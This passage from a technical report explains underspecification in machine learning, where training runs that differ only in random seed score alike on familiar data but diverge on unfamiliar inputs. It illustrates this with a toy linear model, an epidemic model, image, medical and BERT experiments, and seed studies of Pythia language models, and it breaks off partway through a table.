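# Underspecification: how the same training can produce different learned solutions

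## What does it mean for training to leave the solution open?

In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on the usual tests, which use data like the training data. These models may behave quite differently on other inputs, and which one a developer gets can depend on a random number. The term comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022), which applies it to the "pipeline", the full procedure for training and validating a model. Strictly speaking, then, the pipeline is underspecified, not any one model it produces.

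People who build a model nearly always want more from it than a good score. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, Google researchers D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe underspecification as the gap between the requirements builders have in mind and those their pipeline enforces. For example, a hospital wants a model that reads eye scans from next year's camera as well as from this year's. If nothing in the pipeline depends on next year's camera, the model may or may not read its scans well, and in experiments this varied between otherwise identical training runs.

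### How a model gets its weights

A model here is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a sentence, and returns an output, such as a label or the next word. Most current models are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers do not write the rules that such a model follows. A training algorithm adjusts the weights in response to mistakes, and whatever rules the model has are implicit in the final weights.

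The loss measures how bad a mistake is. It is zero or small when the output is right and larger the further off the output is. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times, usually on a small batch of examples at each step. The main sources of randomness are the initial weights and the order of the examples, both of which are fixed by a single number called the seed. Two runs with different seeds still use the same procedure, data, and loss function.

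A model could reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so developers set some examples aside at random and score the finished model on those. This held-out test is a good guard against memorising. But the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples (in-distribution), so the test doesn't measure how the model performs on inputs from a different source (out-of-distribution), such as hospital scans taken with a new type of camera.

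Large language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model starts from random weights and learns from an enormous body of text, becoming a base model. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and trains them further, on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, where a reward for good outputs replaces the loss. In either stage, the training incentives are what the loss or reward favours, but only on the inputs that training presents.

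### The near-optimal set

To put this exactly, let (X, Y) be an input and its correct output, drawn at random from the source of the training data. The risk of a model f is its expected loss on such a draw:

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can compute R directly, since it averages over every example that the source might produce, but the held-out score estimates it. Now let F be the set of all models that the procedure could return, and R\* the lowest risk among them. The near-optimal set is

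F\* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R\* + ε }

where ε is a tolerance so small that nobody would prefer one model to another on account of it. The procedure is underspecified when F\* contains many distinct models. It is a practical problem when they differ in some respect that matters to the people using them.

R averages only over inputs that the training source produces. Two models that agree on all of those inputs have the same risk, however much they disagree on others. Collecting more data from the same source improves the estimate of R, but it cannot separate models whose risks are equal. So underspecification is not simply a shortage of data, although a shortage makes it worse.

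The training loss on a finite sample leaves even more open than the risk does. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that there are always any number of classifiers that fit the given data perfectly but behave differently on unseen cases. An experiment they recount suggests that this matters in practice for neural networks. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones, and ordinary networks fitted them almost perfectly, though there was no pattern linking images to labels. A network that flexible could presumably also fit the true labels on its training images and give nonsense labels to all other images. Yet when the same networks were trained on the true labels, they did well on held-out images, so something other than the training loss must have steered them away from such solutions.

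### Two features that never differ

A model with only two weights can show how this happens. Its input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. In the training data, both features always equal the label. For example, the input (3, 3) has label 3, and the input (−2, −2) has label −2.

The model outputs (w₁ + w₂)x on an input (x, x), and the right answer is x. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 therefore fits the training examples perfectly, as well as any held-out examples from the same source. These solutions form an infinite line in the plane of possible weights, and the loss is the same at every point on it.

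Gradient descent has to end up somewhere on that line. The error on (x, x) is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)x, and the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is this error times that weight's feature. Both features equal x, so both slopes are (w₁ + w₂ − 1)x². Every step therefore moves both weights by the same amount, and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes.

Take a single training example, (1, 1) with label 1, and let each step be a quarter of the slope. From a start of (0.8, 0) the weights go to (0.85, 0.05), then (0.875, 0.075), then (0.8875, 0.0875), and they close in on (0.9, 0.1). The sum has gone from 0.8 to 1, as the loss demands. The difference is 0.8 throughout. Three different starts give three different models:

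| Starting weights | Final weights | Output on (3, 3) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 3 | 0.8 |
| (0, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) | 3 | −0.8 |

The input (1, −1) serves as a stress test, an evaluation on inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that the ordinary held-out test does not check. On this input the model's output is w₁ − w₂, the one quantity that training cannot change, so each trained model gives exactly the answer it would have given before training. The models disagree less on inputs that differ less from the training data. For (1, 0.9), the second model outputs 0.99 and the third 0.91.

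The same thing happens in linear models of any size. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, show that when a linear model has many perfect fits and gradient descent reaches one of them, it reaches the one closest to where it started. As above, this is because each step is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights cannot move in directions absent from the data. Gruber and Avron (2024), in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks*, write the end point as the sum of the smallest perfect solution and the part of the start that lies in those absent directions. Here the smallest solution is (0.5, 0.5), and the start (0.8, 0) splits into (0.4, 0.4), which training replaces, and (0.4, −0.4), which it leaves unchanged. Adding (0.4, −0.4) to (0.5, 0.5) gives the end point, (0.9, 0.1).

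With plain gradient descent on such a model, the result depends only on the initial weights, not on the order of the data. Deep networks are not linear in their weights, so for them the order can matter too.

The models in the example disagree as much as they do because one start, 0.8, is large. Developers often begin from small random weights, and if the starts were around 0.01, all the models would land close to (0.5, 0.5) and give nearly the same answer on (1, −1). They would agree because they all started small, since the data would still permit every point on the line. The example proves that the loss can leave behaviour open, but it doesn't show how much real training runs differ, which has to be found by experiment.

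A single training example with unequal features would determine the weights. For instance, the input (1, −1) with label 1 forces w₁ − w₂ to equal 1, which leaves (1, 0) as the only perfect solution. Adding a billion more inputs with equal features would not rule out any of the other solutions.

Real data sets often have features that nearly always go together. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, describe photographs in which cars appear in cities and birds in natural scenery. A model can often label these correctly from either the object or the background, and the two methods give different labels only for exceptions such as a bird in a street. A person looking at the photographs knows that the labels refer to objects, but the data do not contain that information. A general rule of preferring shape would not supply it either, since Teney and colleagues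 note that colour can be a sensible feature to use for traffic signs.

### When the best-scoring model is the problem

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures caused by a structural mismatch between the training data and the setting where people use the model. Suppose that surgeons at a clinic ring suspicious moles with ink before photographing them, and that the ink predicts cancer better than anything visible in the skin. The model with the lowest risk then has to rely on the ink. If training succeeds, fifty models trained with different seeds will all fail on a patient whose moles no surgeon has marked.

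A small change turns the two-feature example into a case of this kind. Suppose the second feature still equals the label during training, but the first equals the label plus random noise that is independent of the label and averages zero. Any weight on the first feature now adds noise to the output and raises the expected loss, so (0, 1) is the only model with the lowest risk. With enough data and steps, training from any of the three starts leads to this model, which outputs −1 on the input (1, −1). If the designers wanted the model to follow the first feature, every run fails in the same way.

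Underspecification and structural failure need different remedies. If the procedure is underspecified, F\* may well contain an acceptable model, and a developer with a suitable stress test can look for it among several runs. If the failure is structural, F\* contains no acceptable model, and the developer has to change the data or the objective. The border between the two cases depends on the tolerance ε. If the noise in the first feature is very faint, the model (1, 0) scores almost as well as (0, 1) and so belongs to F\*. Gradient descent also moves very slowly from (1, 0) towards (0, 1) in that case, so a run of ordinary length may stop well short.

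Variation between seeds is thus good evidence that a procedure is underspecified, but agreement between seeds is much weaker evidence that it is not. Agreement across fifty seeds shows that the procedure is consistent, but not that the training incentives dictated the result. If every run shows the same defect, the loss may have forced it, as with the ink, or the loss may have allowed a better model that the procedure never happens to find, as with the small starting weights. Teney and colleagues note that different initial weights do not always produce significantly different models, and they added a penalty that pushes their models to use different features.

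### Older names for related ideas

Statisticians knew much of this before deep learning. Breiman (2001) named the "Rashomon Effect" after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same facts. In his simplest example, a regression may use any five of thirty variables, which gives about 140,000 possible choices. Typically, many of the resulting equations have errors within one per cent of the best but imply different conclusions about which variables matter. He also trained one small neural network 100 times from random initial weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) reports noticing only after the large underspecification study was finished that Breiman had already run a small version of it.

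Later authors call the collection of almost equally good models a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as the models whose measured error is within ε of that of a satisfactory reference model, where ε depends on the application. This set closely resembles F\*, but uses observed error instead of risk. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) uses "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models in the set give conflicting predictions for the same individual, such as when one model accepts an applicant and another rejects them. This can easily happen between models with the same overall error, because they may make mistakes on different people. Teney and colleagues distinguish underspecification from these older ideas, which concern in-distribution data, because they are interested in models that behave differently out-of-distribution.

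### Inductive bias

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, whatever makes a learning procedure favour some over others is called its inductive bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the standard account, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave in 1980. He defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the training examples. The term is not a criticism, since a procedure without any inductive bias would have no basis for predicting cases it had not seen.

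Some inductive biases are restrictions. A linear model, for example, cannot represent a curve. Others are preferences among the solutions a model can represent, which *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) calls soft inductive biases. The paper's running example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the order of the term. If the data lie on a straight line, countless curves also pass through every point, but training selects the line because it has the lowest penalty. The model can still fit a curve if the data require one.

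The designer wrote down the preference in that example, but in the two-feature example, the preference for the perfect fit nearest the starting point is a by-product of using gradient descent. The choice of starting point determines which fit that is. Training deep networks also involves preferences that nobody wrote down, and theorists disagree about what they are.

A model's behaviour on a new input can therefore depend on the training incentives, the inductive bias of the training procedure, and chance events in a particular run. The question for the rest of this report is how much each contributes, especially how much of the behaviour is determined by what training rewards. Runs that differ only in seed give the most direct evidence, because the incentives are the same in every run and cannot explain the differences. Repeating a full training run is expensive for large systems, so comparisons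 between them more often change the data, the prompts or the base model as well. Those comparisons are harder to interpret, because the models may behave differently only because they learned from different data.

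## How differently do identically trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs?

The two-feature model in the previous section is a toy example, but a standard model of epidemics has the same weakness. In a study that first appeared in 2020, D'Amour and colleagues examine the epidemic model, then image classifiers, medical models and language models.

### An epidemic with two unknowns

The SIR model divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. It has two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the average number of days for which that person stays infectious. If S is the number of susceptible people, I the number infected and N the whole population, infections change at the rate

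dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D

The first term is the rate of new infections and the second is the rate of recoveries. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and I changes at a rate close to (β − 1/D)I. Cases therefore grow exponentially, with growth rate β − 1/D. The early data determine this difference but not β or D separately, just as the training data in the two-feature example determined only the sum of the weights.

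Suppose that cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. This fits β = 0.3 with D = 10, and it fits β = 0.7 with D = 2 equally well. With the first pair, each patient infects βD = 3 others at the start, and with the second pair only 1.4. Infections peak once so few people remain susceptible that each patient infects just one other. At that moment the infected share of the population is

1 − (1 + ln βD) / βD

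The first pair gives a peak of 30% and the second gives 4.5%, although nobody could have used the early case counts to tell them apart.

D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from these equations and used gradient descent to fit β and D to its early days. The forecasts varied widely depending on the initial value of D. The simulated epidemic followed the SIR equations exactly, so the bad forecasts cannot be due to a wrong model. Epidemiologists address this problem with outside evidence, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

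The same study analyses a simplified neural network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. In the limit of very large networks and data sets, two such networks with different random first layers have the same in-distribution error. Yet a small shift of the inputs, chosen according to either network's random weights, can roughly triple that network's error while hardly affecting the other's.

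### Retraining and stress-testing

Nobody can list the near-optimal set of a deep network, so D'Amour and colleagues sample from it. They train the same pipeline several times, usually changing only the seed, and check that the held-out scores are nearly equal. Then they give every model the same stress tests. A large spread in the stress-test scores is evidence of underspecification, provided that the held-out scores do not predict the stress-test scores. If they did, the spread would only show that some runs had produced better models, and the tolerance ε would be too loose. D'Amour and colleagues call the method conservative because a few dozen seeds reach only a small part of the near-optimal set, so it can miss a lot of underspecification.

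Researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million other images, 30 times. The BiT runs varied slightly more in setup than the ResNet-50 runs because they used three different schemes for drawing the new initial weights. One stress test, ImageNet-C, adds damage such as pixelation to the ordinary test photographs. Another, ObjectNet, has new photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

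The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. The number in brackets is the standard deviation between runs, which is roughly how far a typical run lies from the average.

| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
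| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, accuracy varies between runs about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only about three times as much on images with altered brightness. How much the training leaves undetermined evidently depends on the kind of damage. Accuracy on the ordinary test did not predict which runs would be most accurate on damaged images.

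All 50 ResNet-50 runs scored about the same on ObjectNet, as the table row shows, but any two runs gave different labels to 51% of the images on average, compared with 25% of the ImageNet images from the same classes. Some of this extra disagreement is expected, because models that mislabel three out of four ObjectNet images can choose many different wrong labels.

### Medical models

In the most practical test, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from eye scans, changing only the random initial weights at the fine-tuning stage. The training scans came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. The ten models differed more on the new camera than on the standard test. Smaller test sets produce more variation by themselves, and the stress test had 287 scans while the standard test had 3,712. After allowing for that, the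 researchers calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). They also compared two of the models' risk estimates with how often patients had the disease. The two models were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the fifth.

Their evidence from skin photographs is much weaker. Ten models for classifying skin conditions seemed to vary more in their accuracy on certain skin types than in their overall accuracy. To see whether small samples could explain this, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels at random and remeasured the variation. For three of the four skin types they report on, chance could easily explain the variation (p = 0.29, 0.42 and 0.54). For the fourth, chance was a less plausible explanation (p = 0.03), but four independent tests would produce at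 least one p-value that low about 11% of the time by chance alone. The researchers call these results exploratory.

A third case involves models that predict kidney injury from hospital records. The researchers trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three network designs, so some of the variation between them reflects design. However, they also compared two models that differed only in seed. When they shifted the recorded times of day in the patients' records, one model's risk estimates changed far more than the other's. Both models reversed some decisions after the shift, but mostly for different patients or at different times. A doctor would not want the hour of a blood test to matter this much, since the hour often reflects hospital routine more than the patient's health.

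### Gender and occupation in BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained its larger version five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each task, producing 100 models per task.

In one task, the model rates how similar two sentences are. To measure stereotyping, the researchers compared its rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". They repeated this for many occupations and correlated the differences with the percentage of workers in each occupation who are women. A model that ignored gender would show no correlation. Among the 100 models, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

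The other task is to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate on the ordinary test, but the correlation with real employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found almost as wide a range, 0.31 to 0.55, across entirely different types of model. The more accurate models were hardly more stereotyped than the others (a rank correlation of 0.08), so a model didn't need strong stereotypes to do well on the task.

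Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to behave similarly, especially on the pronoun task, so the pretraining seed partly determined their behavior.

### A hundred fine-tunings and one shortcut

McCoy, Min and Linzen had earlier examined a single task in more detail in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). Researchers already knew that networks trained on artificial puzzles could vary greatly. In 2018, for example, Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols. All of them scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but their scores on one out-of-distribution test ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. McCoy and colleagues wanted to know whether the same would happen with ordinary English.

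They used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For instance, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". Every word of the second sentence appears in the first, and when this happens in MNLI, the first sentence usually implies the second. A model can therefore get many pairs right by checking for shared words and ignoring grammar.

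McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI pairs, and two models gave the same answer 93% of the time on average.

The stress test, called HANS, includes pairs where the shared-words shortcut gives the wrong answer. The second sentence in each row below does not follow from the first. The last three columns show the 100 models' accuracy in per cent.

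| Type of pair | First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9 | 67 | 33 |
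| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Each HANS question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. On the swapped sentences, the worst models followed the shortcut every time, and the best scored moderately above 50%. No model handled the grammar reliably, so the runs differed in how heavily they relied on the shortcut.

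All the runs failed on passives, and all did well on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer. The failure on passives may come from what MNLI rewards or from an inductive bias that all the runs share, and training with more seeds would not show which.

D'Amour and colleagues later repeated the experiment with their 100 BERT models. Accuracy on MNLI again stayed within about one point and was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on HANS (rank correlation 0.07).

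### Two basins

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many separate low points, and that small accidents of training determine which one a run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this on the same 100 models by mixing their weights. If two runs end with weights θ_A and θ_B, a mixture of them is

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

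where α goes from 0 to 1. When α is 0.5, every weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two models. Each mixture is a working network, so its loss can be measured like any other. If the loss stays low all the way from one model to the other, the two appear to lie in the same basin. If it rises on the way, a barrier separates them.

The two-feature example has no barriers. Averaging the solutions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) gives (0.5, 0.5), which also fits perfectly. In a deep network, however, averaging two good solutions may produce a bad one.

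The height of a barrier is the most by which the loss of a mixture exceeds what the losses at the two ends would lead one to expect:

max over α of [ L(θ(α)) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B) ]

Juneja and colleagues looked for the highest barrier between any two points on the line. This also detects a small hump in the middle of a dip, which a comparison with the ends alone could miss. They measured this barrier for pairs of the 100 models using only the loss on MNLI, then sorted the models into two groups with a clustering algorithm.

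One group had 12 models and the other 88. On HANS pairs that break the shared-words rule, the small group averaged 9.6% and the large group 30.1%. Sorting the models by barriers had therefore separated them by strategy, even though the sorting didn't use HANS. The small group treats a sentence more or less as an unordered collection of words. The large group relies more on sentence structure, but this leads to a different shortcut, treating any clause inside a sentence as implied by it. Given "If the artist slept, the actor ran", such a model may predict that the artist slept. The small group tends to do better on sentences like these, so neither basin contains the ideal model.

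Juneja and colleagues tested whether the models in the worse basin just needed more training by following runs on a different task, recognising questions that mean the same thing. These models also formed two groups. As training continued, models near the border sometimes drifted into the larger group, while those further from it moved closer to the centre of their own group.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the basins. The two groups' MNLI scores also differ slightly, at 84.4% and 83.9%, so under a strict tolerance ε the small group might not count as near-optimal. This problem is worse on the question task, where the ordinary score separates the groups more clearly than the stress test does. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of the 48 models accounted for nearly all the barriers. RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design but longer pretraining, showed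 no clear groups. Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between the basins along which the MNLI loss stays almost constant, so the basins are separate only along straight lines.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used the same models to find where in the network the two strategies diverge. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and tested the combination on MNLI. When the join was early, accuracy depended little on which models they combined. Once the first model supplied more than about three quarters of the layers, accuracy dropped sharply for pairs with different strategies but hardly at all for pairs with the same strategy. The models seem to process their input in much the same way until the last few layers.

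### How much of the variation is noise?

Two runs can get different test scores even if they are equally good. Each makes its own mistakes, and a test set may happen to contain more of the images that one of them gets wrong. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argues that most of the usual variation in test scores between seeds arises this way.

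He trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with 10,000 for testing. He used 0, 4, 16 or 64 passes through the data and repeated each set-up 60,000 times. After 64 passes, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points, a larger gap than some published improvements.

If some random seeds produce better models, a run that does well on half of the test images should also do well on the other half. Jordan tested this by splitting the test set in two. The best quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second half.

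He then asked how much variation there would be if a run's errors were independent, so that a mistake on one image made a mistake on any other neither more nor less likely. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. With independent errors, each image is like the toss of its own biased coin, and the variance of the test error over n images is

(1/n²) × the sum over all images of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

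For the 64-pass runs, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The measured value was 0.149.

The true spread is the spread in accuracy that would remain on an endless supply of new test images. Jordan proves that its variance is the measured variance minus the variance from independent errors, apart from a correction factor very close to 1. Here 0.149² − 0.145² is about 0.034², and his unrounded figures give a true standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points. For networks trained for only four passes through the training data, it was 0.52 points, so the runs become nearly equal in accuracy only after enough training.

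Training determines very precisely how many of these test images a network gets wrong, but not which ones. After 128 passes, two runs with different seeds still disagreed on about 5% of the images. They disagreed almost as often when Jordan kept the seed the same and multiplied one randomly chosen initial weight by 1.001. It also made little difference which source of randomness he varied. Changing only the initial weights, with the order of the data fixed, produced about as much variation in accuracy as changing all the sources of randomness.

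Jordan found two exceptions to his conclusion that networks trained with different seeds have nearly equal true accuracy. The first is unstable fine-tuning. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small set of paraphrases, and estimated that the standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The larger model's runs really differ in quality, but this isn't strictly underspecification, because runs that score several points lower on the ordinary test are not near-optimal. McCoy and colleagues used the smaller, more stable BERT, and all their runs did well on the ordinary test.

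The second exception is distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated a true standard deviation in accuracy of 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary test. On three sets of unfamiliar images, it was five to eight times as large, ranging from 0.179 points to 0.257 points on black-and-white sketches. These differences in average accuracy are still small compared with those on pixelated images or swapped sentences.

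His formula also applies to the earlier experiments. If errors are independent, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average accuracy and n is the number of test examples. ImageNet-C has 50,000 test images for each kind of damage, so at an average accuracy of 19.7% the limit is 0.18 points. The measured spread on pixelated images was 2.4 points. For the swapped sentences, average accuracy was 19%, so a test of 1,000 pairs would have a limit of 1.2 points. The measured spread was 17 points. Noise from the choice of test examples is far too small to explain either result.

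The errors in these tests must therefore be correlated. A model that relies heavily on shared words will get most of the swapped sentences wrong, while one that relies on them less will get many right. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) tracked a model's predictions during training and found groups of HANS examples whose predictions rose and fell together. The predictions for MNLI examples were only weakly correlated.

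Identically trained networks may also differ more on unfamiliar inputs because those inputs are harder. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) separates the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity in a speech-recognition model trained with six seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.1% of the average error rate on easy recordings from the training source, 4.7% on hard recordings from that source, and 18.6% on recordings from a different source. Difficulty accounts for some of the increase, but most of it came with the change of source. The gap between the highest and lowest error rates was 0.04 percentage points on the easy recordings and 8.57 points on the new source.

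Jordan's result also does not cover every measure of quality on familiar inputs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the share of inputs for which one can prove that no small change would alter the model's answer. Across only ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8 points. On one data set, the seeds that did well on some test inputs nearly always did well on others too (a correlation of 96%), while on another the relationship was weaker (46%). For image generators, *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports that retraining changes a standard quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same trained model. In both cases, the training loss does not measure exactly what the test measures, so runs can differ on the test.

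### What this means for comparing methods

Researchers often support a new method by training one model with it and one without, then reporting a gain of about a point. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found that changing the seed affected text-classification scores far more than did the minor design changes that many papers report.

Some of the variation that people attribute to seeds arises when models are tested, so it is not evidence that the same training can produce different solutions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine trained models 20 times each on mathematics problems. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, although the weights never changed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and one of the tests had only 30 problems, so each answer was worth more than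 three points.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, estimated how much retraining should weaken such claims in medical imaging. Christodoulou and colleagues had calculated earlier that year that 86% of papers on image classification claimed a winner with more than a 5% risk that the supposed loser was really as good or better. That calculation allowed for the limited number of test scans but not for the seed. For models that outline organs or tumours, Sanchez and colleagues add the missing uncertainty as follows:

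SE² = SE_test² + δ_A² + δ_B²

SE is the standard error of the difference between methods A and B, SE_test is the part that comes from the choice of test scans, and δ_A and δ_B are the methods' standard deviations between seeds. They set both δs to one point, which is typical of published measurements. With their typical values for the other quantities, including the seed terms raises the lead a method needs to bring the risk below 5% from 2.7 points to about 3.5 on 100 test scans, and from 0.8 points to 2.5 on 1,000.

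More scans reduce only the first term. Even with unlimited scans, the formula requires a lead of 2.3 points, and a lead of one point would leave a 24% chance that the ranking is wrong.

These figures are probably too pessimistic. The one-point estimate comes from studies with 16 to 188 test scans. On sets that small, much of the variation between seeds may be the kind of noise Jordan described. The formula's first term already allows for that noise, so the formula counts some of it twice. Sanchez and colleagues accept that they may overestimate the risk for large test sets, though they expect variation within particular groups of patients could remain substantial.

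Researchers can compare methods more fairly by training each one several times and averaging the results, which reduces the variation due to random seeds. But a hospital installs one model, and it cannot tell from an average over other runs how that model will handle scans from a new camera.

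## Do pretraining and larger scale remove the differences?

BERT and ResNet-50 are small by current standards, and many of the BERT runs in the previous section started from the same pretrained weights. Larger models trained on more text might differ less from each other. There is a mathematical reason to expect this, at least on text like the training data.

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Let p be the true probabilities in some context and q the model's. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the average loss into two parts:

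L(q) = H + E[KL(p‖q)]

H is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For one context, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

where the sum runs over every possible next token y. The divergence is zero only when p and q are identical. Only one set of predictions therefore reaches the lowest possible loss, and runs that all come close to it must also come close to each other.

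This argument has two gaps. The average leaves out unfamiliar contexts and gives very little weight to rare ones. Real models also have a loss well above the lowest possible, so they can differ even on familiar text.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

Pythia is a family of openly available language models. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). Including the original models, there are ten runs per size and 50 in all. Every run uses the same settings and the same 300 billion tokens of English text. Only the random seed differs between runs. It affects the initial weights and how the training software shuffles documents and packs them into batches.

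Runs of the same size mostly had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and improved at similar points in training. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well for different seeds.

To see whether the runs also gave the same answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

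κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, κ between runs with different seeds was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, two such runs would give the same answer about 62% of the time.

More training did not raise this figure. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had just begun to do better than guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs were then choosing the same wrong default answer. Agreement fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Meanwhile, each run's answers moved steadily closer to its own final answers, but those final answers still differed between runs.

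Scores on tests of gender bias varied considerably between models trained with different seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this variation to small and unreliable tests, so it is weak evidence that the models' biases really differed.

Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were clear outliers. Their loss spiked during training and their accuracy dropped. To see when they went wrong, van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each saved step with statistics such as their overall size, then sorted the steps into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The outliers departed from this order long before their scores fell, and later went back to earlier states. The method is less useful as an early warning, because predictions of a run's final accuracy became reliable only after about 120,000 steps.

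Failures like these also occur outside Pythia. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that three of eight language models that differed only in initial weights and data order came out broken. Like the unstable BERT fine-tunings, such runs are not strictly cases of underspecification.

### Which words the runs come to agree on

Kappa compares only the models' final choices. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared all the probabilities behind those choices. For each context, they calculated the divergence between two runs' predictions, KL(q_A‖q_B), and averaged it over pairs of seeds. Suppose one run gives two possible next words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 50% each. The divergence of the first from the second is 0.37, using natural logarithms. It would be zero if both runs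 gave the same probabilities.

They applied this measure to five of the ten Pythia seeds at each size, using 4,662 tokens of held-out text. The runs went through four phases:

| Training steps | What the models predict | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All tokens are about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Common words are likely, whatever the context | Falls sharply |
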